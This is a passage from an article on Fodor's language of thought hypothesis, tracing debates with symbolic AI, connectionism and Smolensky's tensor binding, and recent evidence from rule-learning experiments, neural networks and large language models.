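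The comparison with height also leaves part of Stich's worry unanswered. It shows that laws about content can be true, but not that the content of a belief makes anything happen. Philosophers such as Tyler Burge and Christopher Peacocke have given up the formality condition for this reason. On their view, a symbol's meaning can affect a computation even if nothing in the system represents that meaning. Rescorla compares meaning to a baseball's momentum, which helps break a window even though the window does not represent it. Fodor wrote in 1990 that if his wanting something was not literally responsible for his reaching for it, "it's the end of the world." He kept the formality condition and continued trying to reconcile it with the causal role of content.

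### Fodor and symbolic AI

In the 1980 paper, Fodor compared the mind to a Turing machine with sense organs that write on its tape. This view is close to Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis but differs from it in several ways, although philosophers have often treated the two as one doctrine.

| | Fodor | Newell and Simon |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim is about | Humans and other animals that think | Anything with general intelligence, including machines |
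| How strong it is | The best explanation available, which a better theory could replace | Symbol systems are both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence |
| Main evidence | Psychologists' theories of choice, learning and perception | Working programs, with psychological models as further support |
| What the symbols are like | Sentences whose meaning depends on their parts and arrangement | Any physical patterns that a system can combine, copy and change |
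| How symbols refer | Through causal relations between the thinker and the world, which the computations do not settle | An expression lets the system affect an object or act in a way that depends on it |

Because of these differences, evidence against one claim may not count against the other. An intelligent machine that used no symbols would refute Newell and Simon's claim that symbols are necessary for intelligence, but people might still think in Mentalese. And a symbolic program that played perfect chess would not show that human players use similar symbols. Rey similarly argues that Fodor's theory does not imply that AI programs reveal much about the mind, since their designers mostly want machines that solve problems, by whatever means.

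Fodor's theory probably came to stand for symbolic AI because he spelled out the assumptions about meaning, belief and reasoning behind a symbolic account of the mind, which gave philosophers definite claims to dispute. Philosophers also encountered his theory and symbolic AI together in *Mind Design*, which included his 1980 paper, Newell and Simon's lecture, technical work by the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and David Marr, and attacks on AI by Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

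There is less evidence that AI researchers used his theory. In *The Foundations of Psychology* (1982), a report from Carnegie Mellon University's computer science department, Jon Doyle discussed Fodor's view of thoughts as attitudes towards representations and described a "remarkable convergence" between the philosophy of mind and AI. But "convergence" implies that the two lines of work were separate, and Doyle was using Fodor to ask what a mind is, not to design a program. Researchers had been writing symbolic programs long before Fodor's book and did not need it to continue.

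Fodor was often hostile to AI. In "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), he attacked procedural semantics, the idea that the meaning of a sentence is the set of instructions a computer derives from it. He argued that turning English into machine instructions is only translation and does not explain how either language refers to the world.

Fodor repeated the point in 1980 with Terry Winograd's program, which answered questions about coloured blocks and carried out orders to move them. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the computer's memory as if they did. Fodor remarked that "all its beliefs are false" and that this made no difference to the program. He also denied that a machine would be referring to the pitcher Robin Roberts if it printed that Roberts won 28 games.

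The same reasoning applies to Fodor's own theory. If computation does not make a machine's symbols refer to Roberts, it does not make a person's Mentalese symbols refer to him either. Fodor accepted this and thought that a person's causal relations to Roberts must make the symbols refer to him, but in 1980 he doubted that psychologists would ever have a science of such relations. He objected to the claim that programs explain meaning, but not to treating thought as computation.

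Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, found it baffling that Fodor showed little interest in the representation languages AI researchers were building, since Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to a representation. Dennett accused him of refuting general principles instead of actual models, and noted that Philip Johnson-Laird, a psychologist who defended procedural semantics, had made the same complaint in 1978. Dennett was a long-standing opponent of Fodor and one of his targets.

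The hostility continued when Fodor and Ernest Lepore later criticised a book by the computational linguist James Pustejovsky. *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back* treats their criticism as an attack on the whole symbolic approach to language processing. The paper defends that approach partly by citing its practical results in fields such as machine translation.

### Simplicity, relevance and the limits of computation

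Fodor never claimed that computation explains all of thinking. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception and the analysis of speech depend on "modules", fast and automatic systems that use only their own store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system cannot use what the person knows. Fodor thought that computational theories worked well for modules, but he was much more pessimistic about the "central" thinking in which people decide what to believe, because almost anything they know may turn out to matter.

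He developed this argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), a reply to Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works*. A classical computation operates on symbols according to their form. But whether a thought is relevant, or makes a plan simpler, depends on what else the person believes and intends. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. The Mentalese sentence has the same form in both cases, so its form alone cannot determine how much the thought complicates a plan.

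John Collins (2001), in *Fodor Encapsulated*, uses a vending machine to illustrate the problem. The machine releases a drink when someone inserts a fifty-pence coin, but it responds to the coin's size, shape and density. The coin's value depends on banks, laws and police, which no mechanism inside the machine can detect. Fodor thought that a process that reads only the form of a single sentence could not detect simplicity or relevance either.

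A computer could instead examine the whole plan. "Sail to Chicago tomorrow" and "no wind tomorrow" together form a larger representation, which differs in form from the one made up of "drive to Chicago tomorrow" and "no wind tomorrow". Fodor allowed for this but thought that the computer might have to examine all its beliefs at once. Three beliefs can contradict one another even when any two of them are compatible, so comparing beliefs in pairs is not enough. A thousand beliefs form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

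*Yes, it does*, a reply to Fodor's book, separates the problem of how a thought affects a larger plan from the problem of relevance. Relevance is the harder problem. A computer can work out how the wind affects a sailing plan once it considers the two together, but it first has to pick out the wind from everything else it knows.

Fodor's argument also affects his own earlier account of learning, one of the three cases on which he had built his argument for Mentalese. In 1975 he had relied on learners ranking hypotheses by simplicity, which he took to depend on each hypothesis's words and syntax. In 2000 he wrote that the complexity of a thought "is not intrinsic: it depends on the context". The 1975 account may still be adequate for someone sorting cards in a laboratory, where little else matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation of how people choose between theories about the world.

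Fodor advised psychologists to leave the problem alone until somebody had a good idea. In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), Pinker replied that Fodor had underestimated computers and overestimated people. He wrote that nobody thinks the mind is built like a Turing machine. Practical computers have layers of software that let them respond to large bodies of information. A search engine, for instance, builds an index of the web in advance and uses it to find the page most relevant to a query. Even a very crude program for planning journeys would check the wind before a trip by sail.

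Pinker also objected that Fodor took many of his examples from the history of science. Thousands of scientists working over centuries discovered that heavy objects need not fall faster than light ones, so the discovery is weak evidence of what one person can work out in a few seconds. People who have to judge alone rely on rough rules, such as following a brother-in-law's advice, and often go wrong. Fodor had anticipated part of this reply. Someone who relies on Jones's advice about potato futures has to decide how far to trust Jones, and that decision may again depend on anything the person knows. Pinker answered that people do not make such decisions reliably either, citing the dot-com bubble.

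This is a fair answer to any claim that human judgement is nearly perfect. It is less effective against the weaker claim that people often notice that something is relevant when nobody had prepared them for it. A programmer who expects wind to matter can add a check for it, but cannot add one for every fact that might affect a journey.

Pinker's more ambitious proposal was a constraint network. Each unit stands for a possible state of affairs, and links between units strengthen combinations that fit together and weaken those that conflict. One such network interprets a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways. Its units represent rival readings of each corner and edge, and they influence their neighbours until the network settles on one cube. No unit processes the whole drawing, but the final interpretation is consistent throughout. Fodor had thought local processes could not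 produce this sort of result.

The designer of a network that interprets a cube knows in advance which corners bear on which, but somebody still has to explain how the right links between a person's beliefs come to exist. Pinker suggested a mixture of innate tuning, experience and deduction. He agreed with Fodor that the most popular networks of this kind could not represent the logical structure of a thought, and he put his hopes in hybrids of networks and symbols.

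## Neural networks and the language of thought, 1988 to 2026

Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had already used a network similar to the one Pinker described, which settles on one reading of a drawn cube, as an example in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). The paper attacked the idea that neural networks could replace symbols in the theory of mind. A neural network, or connectionist model, consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit adds up the activity that reaches it and passes activity on, and the network learns through small changes to the weights. It has no tape or central processor. In the mid-1980s many psychologists and philosophers hoped that such models would displace the symbolic approach.

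Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that these networks contain representations, since a unit in the cube network stands for some feature of the cube. They objected that the representations have no parts. Suppose a network has one unit for "A and B" and another for "A". Training can strengthen the connection between them until the first unit switches on the second, which looks like an inference. But the "A" in the first unit's label is only for the reader, and nothing in the unit corresponds to it. The connection also doesn't help with "C and D", which needs its own unit and connection. A machine that copies whatever comes before "and" handles both cases with one operation.

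### The 1988 dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's most influential argument was about systematicity, which was already a problem for Putnam's machine states. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the two thoughts are Mentalese sentences made of the same three words, a mind that can build one has everything it needs to build the other. Unlike the argument from productivity, this argument does not depend on an unlimited capacity that nobody could display.

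Fodor and Pylyshyn took systematicity to be a psychological law that a theory of the mind ought to explain. On this view, connectionists face a dilemma. A network that contains structured symbols may describe how the brain runs Mentalese, much as a circuit diagram describes how a computer runs a program, but then it is not an alternative to Mentalese. A network without such symbols is an alternative, but it leaves the law unexplained.

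Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can be systematic, since a network can implement a classical computer and so do whatever one does. They objected, as Rescorla explains, that one could just as well build a network that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Connectionism does not rule out such a network, so it does not explain why we never encounter minds with that limitation.

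In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) describe a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where aRb means that a stands in relation R to b. A mind could store the four as a list and use them perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why it has four entries instead of three. If every mind of this kind turned out to have all four, explaining this would require referring to the parts the sentences share.

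Critics disputed almost every step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Patricia and Paul Churchland denied that a mature science of the mind would mention representations at all. David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick suggested that evolution, rather than inner structure, explains why thought is systematic. Dennett and others thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn had exaggerated how systematic thought is. The evidence that it is systematic comes mainly from introspection and from what people can say and understand, and neither source is available for animals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an alternative argument for animals, based on learning: a creature that can learn that a stands in some relation to b can also learn that b stands in that relation to a.

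### Smolensky's reply

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assumed that connectionists do without structured representations, when many were trying to build them. Paul Smolensky made the most influential attempt. He represented words as vectors, which are lists of numbers that a network can hold as levels of activity across its units.

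In an invented example, the sentences "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are represented with (1, 2) for John and (3, 5) for Mary, leaving out the verb because it is the same in both. Adding the names gives (4, 7) either way, so the sum doesn't distinguish the two sentences. Smolensky's remedy was to bind each word to a role before adding. In the example, the agent (the one who loves) is (1, 1), and the patient (the one who is loved) is (1, −1). Binding a name to a role means multiplying each number in the name by each number in the role, which gives a grid of numbers, or matrix.

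| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Names simply added | (4, 7) | (4, 7) |
| Agent's name bound to its role | rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) | rows (3, 3) and (5, 5) |
| Patient's name bound to its role | rows (3, −3) and (5, −5) | rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) |
| The two matrices added | rows (4, −2) and (7, −3) | rows (4, 2) and (7, 3) |

The final matrices differ, and each still encodes which person has which role. Adding the two numbers in each row of the first matrix and halving the results gives (1, 2), which is John, the agent. Subtracting the second number in each row from the first and halving the results gives (3, 5), which is Mary.

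Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this kind of structure does not explain systematicity. In a classical symbol system, the parts are present whenever the whole is, so anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has also written "John". But neither (1, 2) nor (3, 5) appears as a row or column of the first matrix, and a network would have to compute them. Fodor and McLaughlin accepted that such matrices have parts "in an extended sense", but argued that a mechanism must respond to the parts of its symbols to reason by their form, and that it cannot respond to parts that aren't there.

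David Chalmers and others replied that a network can respond to this sort of structure directly, and the example supports them. To turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", a network only has to change the sign of the second number in each row, which it can do without recovering John or Mary. The same step works for any two names.

The original dilemma still applies to this example. Somebody had to choose role vectors that keep agent and patient apart. If both roles had been (1, 1), the two sentences would have produced the same matrix. Smolensky accepted that symbols provide systematicity almost automatically, whereas a network designer has to work for it. Murat Aydede also questioned whether a network that processes such structure is an alternative to Mentalese, since it might just be Mentalese in an unfamiliar physical form.

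The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa applied the demand for a guarantee to Fodor's own theory. He argued that structured symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, because it also depends on the grammar. A version of Mentalese could allow "John" only before "loves" and "Mary" only after it. Its sentences would have parts, and their meanings would depend on those parts, but a mind that used it could not think that Mary loves John.

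Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that such a grammar is possible, but reply that it needs an extra restriction, so symbol systems are still systematic "by default". This claim is weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. It explains the law only if minds use the simpler grammar, and something else, such as evolution or learning, has to explain why they do. A connectionist could appeal to evolution or learning too.

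### The revival in psychology

The dispute became somewhat less active after the 1990s. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) revived the case for Mentalese with different evidence. They largely set systematicity aside and listed six properties they expect to find together in a language-like system.

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One can delete "red" from "a red dog" and keep the rest. Taking the red out of a picture of a red dog removes the dog as well |
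| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved |
| Predicate–argument structure | Applying "fly" to "pigs" gives something true or false |
| Logical operators | The system has symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" |
| Inferential promiscuity | The symbols feed automatic inferences, without help from a spoken language |
| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for bottles without showing any particular shape or colour |

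No single property is essential, and a mind may contain several such languages alongside maps and images. This makes the hypothesis easier to study piece by piece but harder to refute, because a system that lacks one property may still count as language-like. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues deny that Smolensky's matrices have the second property, arguing that binding does not preserve the original symbols. In the small example above, however, the same vector for John can be recovered from either role.

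One of their main pieces of evidence is an experiment that Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman published in 2016. It resembles the card-sorting task Fodor discussed in 1975 but is much larger. Participants saw sets of one to five objects that differed in size, colour and shape. They had to pick out the ones that were "wudsy", an invented word, and were shown the right answers after each set. The experiment used 112 different rules for what counted as "wudsy". Some were as simple as "blue", while others depended on the rest of the set, such as "the same shape as a yellow object".

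The researchers then built computer models that learned from the same examples but had different inner vocabularies, and compared the models' answers with people's. Models that only measured similarity to earlier examples matched people's answers poorly. Those with a single logical operator, such as "not both", matched them better, and those with a full set including "and", "or", "not" and "if" did better still. The best models also had symbols for "all" and "some".

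The comparison between one operator and the full set is especially useful because both can express the same rules. Anything one can say with "and", "or" and "not" one can also say with "not both" alone, only at greater length. The difference in fit is therefore evidence about how people represent the rules. The experiment supports Fodor in the same way as Bruner's and has the same limit, since the participants already spoke a language with words for "and" and "or".

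The models in this experiment belong to a family called the probabilistic language of thought, in which a thought is like a small program. The program for "the tallest object that is blue or green" keeps the blue and green objects, then picks the tallest. A learner first gives shorter programs a higher probability, then adjusts the probabilities to fit the examples.

Suppose each extra symbol halves a rule's starting probability. "Blue" has one symbol and "blue or green" has three, so the learner begins by favouring "blue" by 4 to 1. Suppose also that labels follow the true rule nine times in ten. If a green object is labelled "wudsy", that label is nine times as likely under "blue or green" as under "blue", so the odds become 9 to 4 in favour of the longer rule. Fodor had said in 1975 that learners must rank hypotheses by their simplicity in the inner language, and these models express that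 ranking as probabilities.

Similar models have done well with geometry. Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues asked people to find the odd shape out in a group. They tested French adults, French kindergartners, and Himba adults in southern Africa who had no formal schooling. A model that stored each shape as a list of properties matched people better than the neural networks they tried. The Himba participants had no words for geometric shapes, so they were unlikely to be relying on spoken descriptions.

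The evidence for logical symbols in animals and infants is weaker. In the four-cup test, an experimenter hides one reward in each of two pairs of cups, then shows that one cup is empty. A child who reasons "it is in this one or that one, and not in this one" should choose the other cup of that pair, where a reward is certain. But a child might also succeed by picturing where the rewards could be. Carey (2023), who helped develop the test, concluded that animals and children who do not yet speak probably do not make logical inferences.

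Lupyan (2023) went further in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, arguing that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all fit human thinking poorly. He thinks the hypothesis describes how people ought to think. *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023) takes the milder position that language-of-thought models can usefully summarize mental processes that do not quite meet the requirements for a language.

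### Thinking without the language areas

In a November 2026 interview in Nautilus, *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?*, the MIT cognitive scientist Evelina Fedorenko was more favourable, calling the probabilistic language of thought "the field's current best guess" about the form of much human thinking.

Fedorenko's own research bears most directly on whether people think in a spoken language. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language ability to brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve sudoku puzzles and make social judgments. Brain imaging also shows that the areas that are highly active when people speak or listen show little activity when they solve a mathematical problem or work out what someone else believes. Other areas are active during those tasks.

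This is better evidence than Fodor had in 1975 that adults who speak English do not need it for all their thinking. It does not settle whether they needed English to acquire some of these abilities, since adults with aphasia usually learned to speak long before the damage. Nor does brain activity outside the language areas show whether the active regions use sentences, maps or something like Smolensky's matrices. Fedorenko also reports that separate regions handle physical, social and abstract reasoning, so if there is an inner code, there may be more than one.

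### Testing a network for systematicity

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used tiny artificial languages in which some words name coloured discs and others are instructions. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. They trained a network on a great many of these languages, giving it a few examples from each and then a new phrase to interpret. In the test, the new phrase combined the instructions with a word that had appeared in the examples only by itself. Human participants did the same task without special training, and the network closely matched their behaviour.

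Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They kept its test language but generated 100 new phrases, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. One phrase that it often got wrong differed by a single word from a phrase it had mastered. Its accuracy on that phrase was 62% when green was the colour it had seen only in isolation, and 16% when yellow was.

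The network did worst just outside the range it was trained on. It had learned instructions that produced between two and eight discs, and it could learn to repeat a disc any number of times within that range, though less reliably at higher numbers. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any instructions of length four, those networks could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times.

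These results are strong evidence against the claim that this network is systematic even in its behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give the new phrases to people, but it is hard to imagine someone who can repeat a disc eight times but cannot repeat it once. Their broader conclusion, that current general-purpose networks do not behave systematically, has less support, because they tested only one small network and its variants. The only large language model they discuss is GPT-4, which scored 58% on the original task in 2023 and is far weaker than the models of 2026.

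### Language models and human rule learning

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave the "wudsy" task to large language models, replacing the pictures with descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle". These models are neural networks trained mainly to predict the next word of a text, and nobody builds logical symbols into them.

In the first of four experiments, they tested ten models and measured accuracy on the last quarter of each list, when a learner has seen most of the examples. People averaged 83.5%, Google's small model Gemma-7B scored 84.0%, and GPT-4 scored 81.3%. On the simpler rules, which need only "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 scored 98.7% and people scored 93.2%.

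In the second experiment, GPT-4 also had to give the rule it was using. On the simpler rules, the rule it gave matched its own choices 96.3% of the time, but its final version was equivalent to the true rule in only 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the symbolic model. It tended to string features together. For "circle or blue", it gave the correct but roundabout "blue or (yellow or green circle)". It never gave the true rule for the harder rules, which involve comparisons within the set.

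The third experiment compared the models with people object by object, including their mistakes. The researchers adjusted about 2% of Gemma's weights to fit human answers, then tested it on new lists. It accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, a significantly better fit than the symbolic model's, which had also been tuned to human data. When they trained Gemma on the correct answers instead, it became more accurate but accounted for only 57.6%, so learning the rules could not alone explain its likeness to people.

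In the last experiment, they withheld 20 of the 112 rules during tuning. The fit on those 20 was about as good as before, so the model could apply what it had learned to new combinations of familiar ideas. But tuning barely helped with two rules about the most common or rarest feature in a set, an idea that none of the other rules used.

The experiments undermine one argument for Mentalese, that only models with built-in logical symbols can reproduce how people learn such rules. They do not show that people learn the rules the way Gemma does. Even 2% of Gemma's weights is about 140 million numbers, which gives Gemma far more freedom to fit the data than a symbolic model has. Loo and colleagues also cannot yet say whether the language model's advantage comes from different basic concepts, a different way of choosing between hypotheses, or both.

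### Behaviour and inner structure

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, review the wider evidence and find that the gap between networks' and people's ability to combine familiar ideas is "smaller than ever before". Large language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They can still respond differently when a user changes the capitalisation or misspells a word, but people are not perfectly systematic either. Two of the review's five authors, Lake and Ellie Pavlick, also worked on the experiments with coloured discs and "wudsy" objects, so the review is not an independent assessment of those experiments.

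The review proposes that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, while something more like a neural network describes how the mind solves it. This would give symbols a place in psychology but reject Fodor's view that the steps of thinking themselves operate on symbols. One gap in the proposal is that the networks in question learned from language and computer code, which are symbol systems. They also learned from trillions of words, whereas a child hears perhaps 10 to 100 million.

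Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network uses structured symbols, because a system without them might give the same answers. Researchers have therefore begun to look inside the networks. One group traced how a language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some components detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. Copying a name regardless of which name it is comes close to what a classical machine does with a symbol. But this mechanism fails after small changes to the sentence's syntax, and a rule of grammar should still work after such changes. Griffiths and colleagues think that networks probably fall somewhere between running an ordinary symbol system and having nothing like symbols.

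Neural networks are now also extremely good at work that depends on structured reasoning. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture concerns which optimisation tasks are hard even to approximate, and the proof came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Networks can therefore carry out long, exact chains of inference, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had not denied, and Fodor's claim concerned human minds. A network that proves theorems might have developed inner symbols, which would fit the first half of the 1988 dilemma, but it can also write out its steps in words and formulas, as mathematicians do on paper. If researchers found that it used nothing like Mentalese internally at any stage, that would refute Fodor's argument that such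 reasoning requires an inner language, though people might still have one.
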